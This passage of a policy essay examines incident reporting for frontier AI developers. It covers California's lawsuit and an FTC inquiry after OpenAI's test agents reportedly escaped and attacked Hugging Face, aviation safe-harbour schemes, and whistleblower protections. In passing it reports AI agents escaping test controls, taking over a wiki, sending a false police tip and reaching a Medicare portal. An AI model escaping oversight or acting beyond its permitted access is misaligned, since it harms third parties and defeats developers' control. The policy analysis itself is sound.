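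Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls. Neither CBS News nor Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) mentions a claim that OpenAI should have filed a report under SB 53, so the lawsuit seems unlikely to settle whether the deception branch covered the attack.

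Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would range from $2,500, if the court counts the whole attack as one violation, to about $44 million, if it counts each of the attack's roughly 17,600 actions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the industry more widely. It took early steps in the inquiry before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In mid-October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following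 safety failures* adds that the FTC reportedly plans to send demands to other AI companies later, and that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before.

A deception inquiry could indirectly cover a company's failure to report incidents. A company that advertises its tests as closely controlled while knowing that agents have escaped from them may be misleading customers, even if no law requires it to report the escapes. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

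OpenAI's spokesperson complained to CBS News that California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The complaint has some force, but the attention is not simply a punishment for candour, because OpenAI's agents carried out the most serious known attack and Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI said anything. Still, OpenAI had conceded in its technical report that early signals could have prompted a faster response, and a lawyer advising another developer would notice that Bonta now accuses the company of missing such signals.

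### How aviation protects people who report

Policymakers could also make reporting less risky through a safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties for those who report promptly and fully. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

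A pilot who strays into restricted airspace, for example, can send NASA a report. NASA removes the details that would identify the pilot and returns a dated slip proving that the report arrived. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot shows the slip and meets certain conditions:

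- the pilot filed within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

Filing a report takes a pilot a few minutes, reveals nothing to the regulator, and protects the pilot if they are later found out. Current laws give AI developers no such protection. SB 53 keeps a developer's report from the public but does not stop the Attorney General from using it in a lawsuit against the company.

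NASA has received well over a million reports, but that total doesn't show how many people would have reported without the waiver. Denmark offers better evidence because its rules changed at a known date. Before 2001, an air traffic controller who reported a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could request the report. A new law then made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential, protected controllers who filed them and made failing to report an offence. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, says it received about 15 reports a year before the law and more than 900 in the first year after it.

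An increase of that size is hard to attribute to chance. But legislators changed the duty, the secrecy and the penalties together, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the protection. Many of the new reports also concerned minor events. There is no evidence yet for AI developers, and GovAI sensibly recommends a pilot rather than a permanent scheme.

### A safe harbour for AI developers

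The formula shows why such a scheme is worth trying. Suppose that in the invented case a safe harbour kept the report out of court, reducing the cost of reporting from $20 million to $5 million. With a $1 million fine and $20 million of other losses on exposure, reporting would pay once the chance of discovery passed 24%, down from 95%. Tripling the fine without a safe harbour would lower the threshold only to 87%. No law could remove the whole cost of reporting, though, because some customers would still leave.

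*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Legislators could read this narrowly, as barring use of the report itself against the company, or broadly, as immunity for the incident it describes. The narrow version is much easier to defend. Hugging Face could still sue over the intrusion and obtain OpenAI's logs through the court, but it could not use the report against OpenAI. The broad version would leave victims to bear the losses caused by a developer's mistake.

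The same paper suggests that companies joining a voluntary scheme could pay a sum in advance and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Because the authority would already hold the money, it would avoid a long fight over collecting a fine. A company that failed to report an incident would still lose its money only if somebody found out.

The main argument against safe harbours is that they can excuse negligence, as in a case involving Southwest Airlines. The FAA also runs a scheme that lets airlines avoid a fine by disclosing a violation, stopping it immediately and fixing the cause. In March 2007, Southwest disclosed that 46 of its aircraft had missed mandatory checks for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor then let it fly the same aircraft on 1,451 more flights. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and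 Southwest later settled for $7.5 million.

The rules of that scheme were sound, but the supervisor treated the disclosure as if it had solved the problem. An AI authority with few staff and few companies to supervise could easily become as lenient. It would need to check that the developer had fixed the fault, and a second office should probably review each waiver.

A time limit would exclude some of the worst conduct. If developers had ten days from discovery to warn whoever was affected, Anthropic would probably have qualified for protection over the false tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI would not have qualified over the Medicare portal, because it waited about a month. The five-year condition would be harder to copy. A large developer running thousands of tests will have more than one incident in five years, and excluding it after the first would remove its incentive to report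 the second. It would be fairer to exclude developers that repeat a fault they had promised to fix.

In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes two professors at the University of Virginia's business school on how penalties affect disclosure. Timothy Laseter thinks the worst result would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they fear automatic punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, where a company often knows of a defect that customers and regulators cannot see. He argues that recalls need both incentives to disclose and credible consequences for companies that fail to act. Parker's argument is more persuasive, because a safe harbour does little for a company that expects no penalty for staying silent. The American states' maximum fines are $1 million to $3 million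 per violation, so they can offer companies little by waiving them.

### Employees who know

Employees can raise the chance that a hidden incident is discovered. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of telling an authority, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them speaks is about 10% if ten people know and about 63% if 100 know. In the invented case, a 10% chance would be enough for a $600 million fine to deter silence, but even a 63% chance would not be enough for a $1 million fine. In practice colleagues influence one another, so the true chances could be higher or lower.

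SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from disclosing certain information, or retaliate if they do. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to an action such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Courts can award legal fees to employees who win. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, update the employee who made the disclosure every month on any investigation, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter, except any director the employee has accused.

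This protection covers only employees who reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Hiding a critical safety incident breaks the act, so an employee who reports the concealment is protected. An engineer who knew that agents had taken over a German wiki would have a weaker claim, because the event probably fell below the threshold and endangered nobody's life.

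The act also limits protection by recipient, covering disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The list omits journalists, so the act would not cover the people who spoke to Reuters about the wiki. It also omits the emergency services office, which receives the company's own report. Illinois includes its emergency management agency in the equivalent list. California's general whistleblower law still applies and may fill some of these gaps, including for staff outside the safety teams.

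The EU's AI Office has an online whistleblower tool for anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models, including contractors. According to Help Net Security, they can write in any EU language through a secure inbox, follow the case and answer questions without giving their names. The Office's general complaints form is not anonymous and does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so an insider who used it by mistake could reveal their identity and still have the complaint rejected. Companies that build products on another developer's model have their own channel, which covers incident reporting but requires a name and a reasoned case.

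Article 87 of the AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower directive, which bans retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act. An engineer in San Francisco could report through the EU's inbox, but if her employer identified her, she would probably have to rely on California law to keep her job.
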